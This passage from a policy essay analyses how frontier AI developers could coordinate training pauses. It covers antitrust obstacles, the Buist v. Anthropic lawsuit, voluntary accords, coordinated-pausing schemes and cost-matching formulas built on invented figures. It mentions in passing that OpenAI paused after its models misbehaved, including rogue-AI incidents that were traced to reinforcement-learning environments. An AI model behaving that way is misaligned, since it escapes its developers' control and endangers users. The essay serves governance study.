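None of these documents gives the Forum the power to order a pause or to inspect or fine a member. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the membership rules, members need safety reviews that can delay or suspend deployments. A member must therefore be able to halt a deployment, but is not required to do so. The Forum could presumably expel a member that behaved badly, but the company would lose little except access to warnings, and the remaining members would know less about the developer they most needed to watch. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had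 the same weakness in enforcement.

The Forum has no visible role in pacing AI development. Its published work does not limit how fast members develop models, and when its largest members began discussing pacing, they considered a new safety body instead. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) covered these private talks in September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. They presumably want something the Forum does not provide, although the new body would also depend on companies' willingness to comply.

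The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page also omits SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and all Chinese developers. With the invented figures used earlier, a pause would cost OpenAI 32.5 instead of 10 if SpaceX were the only one of OpenAI's four largest American rivals not to pause.

### Why competition law gets in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors usually break it by fixing prices or limiting output. If developers agreed to delay better models, a court could well conclude that they were limiting output or quality.

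A joint pause costs each developer little because, when every relevant rival pauses, customers have no better model to switch to and the developer is protected from losing business. That loss of choice is also what makes a joint pause objectionable under competition law. Customers may be paying the same subscription for a product that has stopped improving.

Good intentions do not fully protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The court replied that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that a trade association could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Anthropic's collective-action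 argument, that competition drives developers to take too few precautions, has a similar form.

Antitrust law can protect competition in research as well as in prices. In 1969 the big American carmakers settled a case in which the Justice Department accused them of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The comparison with an AI pause is imperfect, because the carmakers were accused of holding back a safety technology, whereas a pause is meant to give safety technology time to catch up.

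Developers would have some good arguments for defending a safety agreement under competition law. Courts judge many agreements by weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it, and common safety standards can help a market by giving customers products they trust. An agreement not to train beyond a set level without a working monitor would be easier to defend than an agreement to stop training until a set date, because developers could still compete to build the monitor. But it would also protect them less from one another, because a rival could meet the condition early and take the lead.

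The Sherman Act also does not prohibit companies from deciding separately to pause. If Google sees OpenAI pause and independently decides to pause too, the two companies have not made an agreement, even if each welcomes the other's decision. The legal risk comes from the assurances they would have to give each other to make matching pauses reliable.

This creates a problem for the most convincing kind of conditional commitment, such as "we will stop for two months if these three companies do". A lawyer could read this as an offer, and a rival's announcement that it was stopping as an acceptance. The Federal Trade Commission can object even if nobody accepts. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a printer of newspaper advertising inserts, which had used a conference call with analysts to tell its only rival the terms on which it would end a price war. Anthropic's promises to delay are probably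 safer, because they depend on the state of competitors' models and safeguards, and Anthropic does not ask anyone to stop in return.

If developers reach an agreement, the cost of pausing gains another term:

**cost = F + R(1 − m) + K**

K is the expected legal cost of an agreement to pause. Pausing by agreement costs less than pausing alone only if K is less than Rm, the competitive loss that the agreement prevents. If R is 90, K must be below 90 when all rivals join, but below 45 when only half do. Legal risk is therefore most likely to deter partial agreements, which are the easiest to arrange.

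The damages in a lawsuit may not be enormous. Suppose 100 million people each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a two-month joint pause made the service worth 5% less than it should have been. Each customer has lost $2, and together they have lost $200 million. American law would triple that to $600 million, and the customers could collect all of it from any one of the companies. This is far below the $16 billion that a two-month delay cost in an earlier example. An injunction would probably worry developers more, because it could end the joint pause itself. Individuals can also go to prison for up to ten years under the Sherman Act, although prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for cartels that fix prices, rig bids or divide up markets.

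### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial, and hope to represent other customers. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. The plaintiffs argue that the slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

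The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say the proposal was Amodei's September essay, which called for developers to pace the frontier. Amodei wrote that government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for several weeks.

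The plaintiffs argue from this sequence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he understood the plan as coordination, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. If the argument succeeds, executives will learn not to ask in public whether cooperation is legal, even though asking in public is better for everyone than cooperating in secret.

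The case is still at an early stage, and the companies have plausible defences. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. Four executives who favour going slower have not necessarily agreed to do so. Working together for several weeks is stronger evidence, but they could have been drafting safety standards. OpenAI also had an independent reason to pause, because its own models had misbehaved. The plaintiffs must also show that they were harmed, which may be hard because both OpenAI and Anthropic were selling stronger models by mid-November.

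The lawsuit may already affect how developers describe their decisions. When Amodei announced Anthropic's delay to pretraining in November, he called the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral". The phrase may simply be accurate, but a careful lawyer would also want a defendant in this case to use it.

Fortune reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or federal agencies for regulation. American courts have long protected companies that lobby the government together, even for rules that would hurt competition. Developers can therefore jointly ask for a law that makes them all pause, although agreeing among themselves to the same pause could be illegal.

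### Waivers and their critics

Amodei's waiver would be narrow, covering certain conversations about safety. A broader one could cover an agreement to slow down. Either would need an act of Congress or a law that already allows an exemption. Several existing laws offer partial protection:

- **A business review letter.** Developers can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue. A favourable answer is reassuring, but it does not stop private plaintiffs such as those in *Buist*.
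- **A research joint venture.** Under a law from 1984, companies that register joint research face only single damages and a more lenient legal test. This could help them develop monitoring tools together. It probably would not cover a promise to stop their other research.
- **A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act.** The government can sponsor an agreement among companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims. It did this in 2020 so that suppliers could coordinate medical equipment during the pandemic. An AI agreement would need a president willing to sponsor it, and Trump has refused to put on the brakes.

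In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller similarly argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests, because they can use existing routes that offer differing degrees of protection and oversight. This supports Altman's decision not to wait, at least for sharing research and warnings. It gives less support to a joint pause, which is much closer to an agreement on output. Even with an American waiver, developers would still be exposed to competition law in other markets, including the European Union.

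Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the developers' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. Their suspicion is reasonable, since an exemption could let a few large companies discuss their plans in private and slow down together while smaller rivals had no say. A leading developer that wrote the safety standards could also choose ones it already met and its competitors would find expensive.

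In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that those concerns were not enough to make him delay Anthropic's share offering. Amodei's warnings could still be true, but this conflict is a good reason for the government to attend any talks, publish the resulting agreement and give it an end date, so that companies cannot keep using a safety exemption after the danger has passed.

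### Four ways to coordinate a pause

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how a joint pause might work. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and warns the other developers, which pause related work too. They all analyse the danger, add safeguards and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already provides for the warning, but not for the pauses.

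Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme and name antitrust law as an obstacle. In the most informal version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and the public puts pressure on those that don't. The legal risk is low because nobody has promised anything, but developers can't rely on others to match a pause. This is roughly what happened in the summer of 2026, when only some of the leading developers are known to have stopped any training.

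Developers could instead sign an agreement to pause whenever one of their models fails. This should considerably raise the chance of matching in an assurance game, but it achieves less in a prisoner's dilemma unless the agreement includes a penalty. Signing also carries the greatest legal risk of the four options, because plaintiffs could point to a written agreement to hold back.

Another version gives a single auditor the job of testing every developer's models, and all the developers agree to pause if any model fails. Developers become more likely to match each other's pauses because the same outsider confirms the danger and can see who has stopped. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could develop into such an auditor. A shared auditor would reduce the need for rivals to exchange secrets, which lowers the legal risk a little. But the developers would still be agreeing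 with each other to obey the auditor, and courts can find a conspiracy among companies that coordinate through a go-between. For example, an appeals court ruled in 2015 that Apple had organised an agreement among book publishers to raise the price of e-books.

Finally, the law could require developers to test their models and pause if they find dangerous abilities. Developers would not need to agree on anything with each other, so there would be almost no antitrust risk. Nearly all the companies the law covers would match each other's precautions, and penalties would make this work even in a prisoner's dilemma. But legislation is slow, and an American law does not bind Chinese developers.

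A drawback of all the versions that stop everyone after one failure is that developers would pause much more often. Suppose there are five developers, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing its tests in a given quarter. A developer would pause in 10% of quarters if it stopped only for its own failures, but in 41% if it stopped whenever any of the five failed.

The scheme can still save money if competition is the main cost of pausing. If F is 10 and R is 90, pausing alone after its own failures costs a developer an average of 10 per quarter, while pausing together after anyone's failure costs about 4. If F is 90 and R is 10, the scheme raises the average cost from 10 to about 37. These figures ignore any advantage a developer would gain when a rival paused alone. People who think competition is the main cost should therefore like the scheme, but those who think a joint pause is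 still expensive have a strong reason to want a trigger that applies only to the most serious failures.

### The Accord, the Paris Call and two proposals

By early December 2026, developers had signed two voluntary commitments, and politicians and Amodei had proposed stricter ones. None yet requires a joint pause.

| Route | Who is covered | What it asks for | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
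| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Company staff, outside auditors hired by the company, and its board | Embarrassment, but no direct legal penalty |
| Paris Call | Ten companies and six countries | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Outside testers, in some cases | Mainly embarrassment |
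| Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework (proposed) | All frontier developers, if they agree | A jointly negotiated limit on pace | Independent third parties | For the developers to negotiate |
| Amodei's waiting period (proposed) | Companies at or near the frontier | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next | Government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | For Congress to decide; Anthropic has suggested large fines for related breaches |

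Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the Accord is not only about machines that far surpass people. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports the phrase "morally binding", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving the terms legal force.

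Under the Accord's first deadlines, the six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Separately, the government's Super Intelligence Force has commissioned a report on risks including loss of control and started work on a system for reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026).

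These steps do little to change what a company would lose by pausing, because the Accord includes no commitment to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". All six signatories can match one another on audits, but a company that adopted audits alone would lose little ground to competitors anyway. The companies also had an unusual degree of influence over the text. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pitched the idea at a state dinner and then drafted the Accord.

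The auditors could still help confirm a pause later, since a company that has to let outsiders examine its controls will find it easier to let them confirm a pause too. Breaking the Accord has no penalty of its own, but a company that publicly and falsely claimed to comply might face a consumer-protection lawsuit like California's against OpenAI.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Its signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Like the Forum's agreement, shared alerts could help a developer decide whether to stop after a rival's accident, but the developer would not learn from them whether the rival had stopped too.

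Each of these groups lacks an important company. SpaceX signed the Accord but does not belong to the Forum. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum and attended the signing of the Accord, but did not sign it. Google and Meta belong to the Forum and signed the Accord, but did not join the Paris Call. Only Anthropic and OpenAI belong to all three groups. They are also the only developers known to have paused training in 2026, so the companies most willing to join are those that least need encouragement to show restraint.

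The Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework is the only one of the four that asks developers to arrange a slowdown themselves. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier developers to establish it immediately. The five signatories, legislators from New York, Illinois and California, argue that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and that developers may have to act before governments can.

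Their statement gives developers no legal protection because it is a request, not a bill. States can exempt companies from federal antitrust law only if they clearly choose to replace competition with regulation and actively supervise what the companies do, and a statement from five legislators does neither. Encouragement from federal officials would not be enough either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and rejected their defence that officials had known about the scheme and tacitly approved it. Developers that did what Bores and colleagues asked could therefore strengthen the case filed against them 15 days after the statement.

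Amodei's November proposal avoids this problem by using federal law. According to Parekh's summary, it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and make them wait four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more restraint Anthropic will accept when its rivals have to match it, though Anthropic may also have wanted to start with a short wait.

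The waiting period is one of five principles. Two others would give the government more direct control over pauses. Testers could block both releases and internal training, and a model could not pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Developers would also have to assess the risks every time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and admit embedded evaluators. Karpf points out that the bank supervisors on whom Amodei models these evaluators are effective only because serious government penalties back them up.

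The size of the penalties would matter a great deal. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government power to block dangerous deployments, with fines that are tied to a developer's global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. If the fine were 4% of revenue, a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year would owe $2 billion. That is only an eighth of what the developer in the earlier example would lose from a two-month delay, so it might choose to break the rule and pay the fine. Blocking the sale of a model built during a compulsory pause would be a stronger deterrent, because it would take away most of what the developer had gained by cheating.

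Amodei would also keep developers' existing liability for the harm they cause, so obeying the new rules would not protect them from lawsuits after an accident. The saving qH in the earlier formula would therefore remain, giving developers a reason to be more careful than the law requires. States could pass stricter rules in most areas.

A law would solve the matching problem only among companies within its jurisdiction. In the earlier example, a 90-day wait set a developer back by 45 days, so two such waits would use up a three-month lead over Chinese developers that did not slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* nevertheless suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. Starting at home makes sense for short waits, and the United States could show China a working system before asking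 it to join one.

Congress may not pass any of this soon. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Democrats will control both houses from January, as Parekh notes, which may help. But a bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

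## Ranking commitments by cost when rivals' conduct is uncertain

Without a law or an enforceable agreement, a developer choosing between safety commitments has to guess how many rivals will match each one. That guess can change how the commitments rank by cost. Suppose it is considering a risk report, monitoring of all its training, and a sixty-day pause. The figures below are invented and in arbitrary units, and the last three columns use the formula F + R(1 − m).

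| Commitment | Own cost (F) | Competitive cost (R) | No rivals match | Half match | All match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Monitoring all training | 25 | 15 | 40 | 32.5 | 25 |
| Sixty-day pause | 10 | 90 | 100 | 55 | 10 |

The pause costs two and a half times as much as monitoring if no rivals match, but less than half as much if they all do. The order changes because most of the cost of the pause is competitive, whereas most of the cost of monitoring is own cost.

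The break-even matching rate is the share of matching rivals above which the pause is cheaper than monitoring. The pause saves 15 in own cost but adds 75(1 − m) in competitive cost. These are equal when 1 − m = 15/75, so the break-even rate is 80%. The risk report has no such rate because its F and R are both lower than those of the other two commitments.

A single ranking therefore assumes a value for m, even if it doesn't state one. The right value depends on who is choosing. A developer that expects to act alone should use the costs with no matching, while a legislator writing a rule for every developer should use those with full matching. If the legislator instead asked developers what it would cost them to pause alone, the answers would overestimate the cost of a compulsory pause tenfold. None of these costs measures how much safety a commitment provides. The risk report, for example,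 always costs the least, but it cannot stop a dangerous training run.

The 80% figure also assumes that rivals match both commitments equally often. If they all matched monitoring, at least 83% would have to match the pause for it to be cheaper than monitoring. If none matched monitoring, 67% would be enough. The range is fairly narrow because rivals have little effect on the cost of monitoring.

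### When one rival keeps going

Suppose the developer incurs the whole of R if even one rival keeps going, because all the customers switch to that rival. The developer then avoids R only if every rival matches its commitment.

With five rivals, each independently 90% likely to match, all five match only 59% of the time. The pause then costs more than monitoring on average, about 47 compared with about 31. Under the straight-line formula, 90% matching would make the pause cost less than monitoring, 19 compared with 26.5.

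On the single-holdout assumption, each rival has to be more reliable when there are more of them:

| Number of relevant rivals | How likely each must be to match before the pause is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 5 | 96% |
| 10 | 98% |

Leaving unreliable rivals out of an agreement does not solve this problem, because a rival outside the agreement can take customers just as easily.

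Rivals also differ in how much they would take if they don't match the commitment. Suppose one close competitor would take 60 of the 90 and four distant ones would take 7.5 each, and the competitive cost of monitoring is split in the same proportions. If the distant rivals are certain to match and the close one is 50% likely to, average reliability is 90%, and the pause costs 40 while monitoring costs 30. If the close rival is certain to match and each distant one is 87.5% likely to, average reliability is still 90%, but the ranking reverses, with the pause costing about 14 and monitoring about 26. The number and kind of rivals therefore matter as much as their average reliability.

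### What developers' records suggest

One way to estimate the chance that rivals will match a commitment is to look at how well developers kept earlier promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that most of them had made in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

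Even the Forum's average is below the 80% break-even rate in the example, but these scores don't measure how likely a company is to pause. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without publicising it scored zero. They also gave credit for useful steps even when a company's other conduct undermined those steps, which could make some scores too generous. The 16 companies did not include xAI, one of the main American developers and now part of SpaceX.

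A developer can also escape a commitment by rewriting it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding section. Zhu's counts imply that 43% of commitments (230 of 536) lost force in one of these ways in a single revision. The rate varied widely. Anthropic's change from version 2.2 to 3.0 affected 56 of 69 commitments, while Google DeepMind's change from 3.0 to 3.1 affected six of 39.

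The 43% figure probably overstates the usual loss because it leaves out Anthropic's minor revisions. Zhu examined one of these and found only five material changes in a policy with 61 commitments. Zhu also used Claude models to help classify the changes, and no second person classified them independently.

A rival that rewrites a promise can truthfully claim that it never broke the promise. Anyone estimating m should therefore compare the rival's conduct with the original wording. Developers' own summaries of their revisions are a poor guide. Zhu found that they did not clearly identify 64% of material changes, including 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI that accelerates research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

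These records are even less useful for predicting a pause, because few developers clearly promised one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks on whether they committed the developer to halting development if its safeguards were inadequate. Four scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. xAI had promised only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

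### Stated conditions, past pauses and legal duties

Developers' stated conditions for pausing are more direct evidence of how rivals would respond. The Future of Life Institute called their support for a pause "heavily conditioned". They would pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company promised to go first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause. On this evidence, a developer that paused alone in July should have expected no rival to match it.

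Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training that summer without any such agreement, and OpenAI did so again in September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI paused by itself after another incident. A developer can therefore do more after an accident than its stated conditions suggest, although those conditions may still be a good guide at other times.

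Executives' views about where the danger lies can also help predict what a rival will do. When OpenAI announced its summer pause, Zuckerberg was arguing that the real danger was the concentration of AI in a few companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026). Someone who believes this has less reason to match a pause, particularly one that keeps the leaders in front. But Meta AI's chief scientist signed the employees' petition, so Zuckerberg's view may not determine what Meta would do.

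If Anthropic's partial match of OpenAI's summer pause counts as a full one, m is 25%, and monitoring costs about 36, less than half as much as the pause. That 25% is probably the best estimate of how often rivals match without an agreement. But it comes from a single episode in which Google, Meta and SpaceX had promised nothing, so an agreement could produce a much higher rate.

Legal duties should make rivals more likely to keep safety commitments, at least when breaking the rules costs more than following them. California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If pausing alone would cost a developer $1 billion, the maximum penalty for one violation would be a thousandth of what the developer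 saves by not pausing.

Developers can also choose what to put in the framework the law covers. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate document to comply with California's law. According to Gallagher, this document defines levels of risk but doesn't tie binding safeguards to them, and the more detailed commitments stay in the voluntary policy. If a framework does not require a pause, a legal duty to follow it gives rivals little assurance that the developer will pause.

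Companies may not comply with a legal duty even when it imposes little burden. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Gallagher's article draws on the same group's work, so the two articles are not entirely independent.

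### Cheap promises and expensive ones

A developer that keeps a low-cost promise may still break a high-cost one. Suppose a rival keeps a promise only if the cost is below some limit, which depends on how much it values safety and its reputation. Outsiders do not know the limit and think it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 120. In the example, pausing alone costs the rival 100, so outsiders think there is about a 17% chance that it would do so. If the rival then publishes a risk report at a cost of 3, outsiders learn only that its limit is above 3, and the chance that it would pause alone is still about 17%.

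Breaking a low-cost promise is more revealing than keeping one, because a rival that will not accept a cost of 3 for a risk report would not accept a cost of 10 for a joint pause. But real companies are less consistent. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not published a model card, a document describing a model and its safety, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that OpenAI had published the equivalent for Deep Research weeks late. OpenAI nevertheless paused training twice the following year. A company may miss the deadline for a low-cost commitment because it is disorganised, but take a pause more seriously because more people are watching.

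Companies also keep some promises because doing so helps their business. All 16 companies in the study by Wang and colleagues reported their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models. But 11 of the 16 provided no evidence that they had kept their promise to protect their models' weights from theft. The difference in what companies disclosed is larger than the difference in what they did, since they have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Even so, a company's record of reporting may be a poor guide to whether it will take more expensive measures.

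A burdensome promise also gives a developer a reason to deny that it applies. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. xAI had a rule against releasing models that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week after publishing the rule, it released a model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply because the model was built for coding.

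An estimate of how likely a rival is to match a commitment should therefore include the chance that it will dispute that the trigger applies. If a rival is 70% likely to admit that the trigger applies, and 90% likely to keep its promise if it admits this, the chance of matching is 63%.

The next test of developers' reliability will be the deadlines under the White House Accord, which also involve promises that are relatively easy to keep. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories have set deadlines for audits and controls, and a January deadline for board reviews. If SpaceX missed these deadlines, its rivals would have a reason to doubt that it would join a pause, but they would learn much less if it met them.

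A rival's refusal to pause alone is also weak evidence about whether it would pause with others. In the example, a joint pause costs the rival 10 instead of 100, so the chance that its limit is high enough is 92% for a joint pause but only 17% for a lone one.

### Why rivals' choices are linked

The 59% chance that all five rivals match assumes that they decide independently. But the same events and pressures affect several developers at once. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents in 2026, and both identified their reinforcement-learning environments as a source of the problem, as Nolan reports. Employees of both companies had also signed the same petition.

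Developers may also weaken their commitments together. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one lab lowers its safety standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. The weakened pledges at four developers fit both this argument and GovAI's worry that others would follow Anthropic, but they do not show that Anthropic started the trend. In 2025, before Anthropic published its new policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both made some of their commitments depend on what rivals do.

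The ranking can reverse again when rivals' decisions are strongly linked. Suppose there is a 90% chance that all five rivals match the commitment and a 10% chance that they all keep going. Even if a single rival could impose the whole competitive cost, the pause now costs 19 on average and monitoring costs 26.5. But the pause has a one in ten chance of costing the developer the full 100. If the rivals decided independently and each imposed an equal share of the competitive cost, that chance would be one in 100,000. A developer that could not survive the full cost should consider this risk as well as the average.

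Rivals' choices may also depend on the developer's own decision. Suppose 85% of rivals would match a pause if the developer committed to it first, but only 60% would pause otherwise. The developer should use 85%, which makes the pause cost 23.5 and monitoring about 27. If it used 60%, it would wrongly estimate the costs at 46 and 31 and conclude that monitoring was cheaper. Developers who estimate m from past conduct may therefore underestimate it, because their rivals have rarely had a firm commitment to respond to. They could also overestimate it, since some rivals in Gan's model respond to one developer's restraint by speeding up.

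### What a kept or broken promise shows

The same invented limits can help us judge a developer's conduct. A developer that promised to pause may keep or break its promise, and its rivals may or may not pause.

| | Rivals keep going | All rivals pause |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | It accepts a cost of 100, so its limit is above 100 | It accepts a cost of 10, so its limit is above 10 |
| **Developer carries on** | It refuses a cost of 100, so its limit is below 100 | It refuses a cost of 10, so its limit is below 10 |

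A developer shows much more resolve by keeping its promise alone than by keeping it under a pact. Only 17% of developers would be willing to pause alone, while 92% would be willing to join a joint pause.

Breaking a promise when nobody else complies is weak evidence against a developer, since 83% of developers would do the same. There is still a 90% chance that it would keep a joint pause. Breaking a matched commitment is much stronger evidence against it, because a developer that refuses a cost of 10 would not pay for monitoring even if all its rivals did. The breach also takes customers from rivals that kept their word. It may reflect the temptation to get ahead more than the cost of pausing, but rivals have good reason to distrust the developer either way.

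Outsiders also need to know why a developer paused. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes online commenters asking whether "paused for safety" could become a way to explain disappointing training runs. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a pause for safety from one that followed a disappointing run. A company whose training run had already failed would give up little by stopping, so its pause would show little resolve.

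OpenAI's finances could support either interpretation of its summer pause. Its revenue rose 18% in the second quarter to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss grew to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic's revenue was more than $11.5 billion. OpenAI therefore had strong reason to keep going, but also reason to want a respectable explanation for any delay. The break-in at Hugging Face makes the safety explanation quite believable, but it also makes the pause weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do without an accident.

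### Fixing the conditions in advance

Taking rivals' conduct into account when judging a developer could reward excuses. A developer could break its promise, point to one rival that had not complied, and ask for leniency. If every developer did this, none would keep the commitment. The Future of Life Institute reports that its reviewers described the retreat from unilateral pause pledges as a "moving goalpost".

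Developers can answer this objection by setting the conditions before they know whether they will want to use them. A useful condition would name the rivals and state what they must do, by what date, and who will decide whether they have done it. The developer could then cite a rival's conduct as a reason to carry on only if the condition allowed it. For example, if three named rivals had to confirm a pause to an evaluator by 1 March, and all did, the developer could not later cite a fourth company's conduct.

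Anthropic's policy is incomplete because it does not name the competitors it refers to and leaves Anthropic to decide whether its conditions for a delay have been met. OpenAI's 2018 charter has a similar weakness. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI first, but does not specify who would judge whether a project qualified.

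Competition law also affects which conditions developers can use. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests that a promise only to stop competing with such a project might count as a unilateral decision. It identifies more legal risk in the shared-auditor version of coordinated pausing, where the condition is clearer but one company's failed test would limit another's output.

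A condition fixed in advance is of little use if the developer can easily change it. GovAI explains that Anthropic's first policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its second policy let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. A developer could make its conditions more credible by promising to give six months' notice of any change and to make no changes during a pause.

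Even a well-defined condition should excuse only the part of the cost that rivals cause. In the example, this competitive cost is 90% of the total for a lone pause, 38% for monitoring and 33% for a risk report. Rivals' conduct can therefore explain why a developer did not pause, but it is a poor explanation for not publishing a risk report, which would have cost 2 even if every rival had published one.

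### A form for comparing commitments

To compare two commitments, a developer or an outsider should first list the relevant rivals and estimate how much of R each could take. They should then estimate the chance that each rival would match the developer's commitment, using a range because the evidence is weak. Rivals that could take much more of R than others should count for more in the matching rate.

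The form below uses the invented figures for monitoring and the pause, with a matching rate somewhere between 60% and 90%.

| Entry | How to calculate it | Monitoring | Sixty-day pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own cost | F | 25 | 10 |
| Competitive cost | R | 15 | 90 |
| Cost alone | F + R | 40 | 100 |
| Cost with partial matching, low estimate | F + R(1 − 0.6) | 31 | 46 |
| Cost with partial matching, high estimate | F + R(1 − 0.9) | 26.5 | 19 |
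| Cost with full matching | F | 25 | 10 |
| Cost if one holdout takes everything | F + R × chance that at least one rival keeps going (41% here) | 31 | 47 |
| Break-even matching rate | 1 − (difference in F ÷ difference in R) | 80% | 80% |

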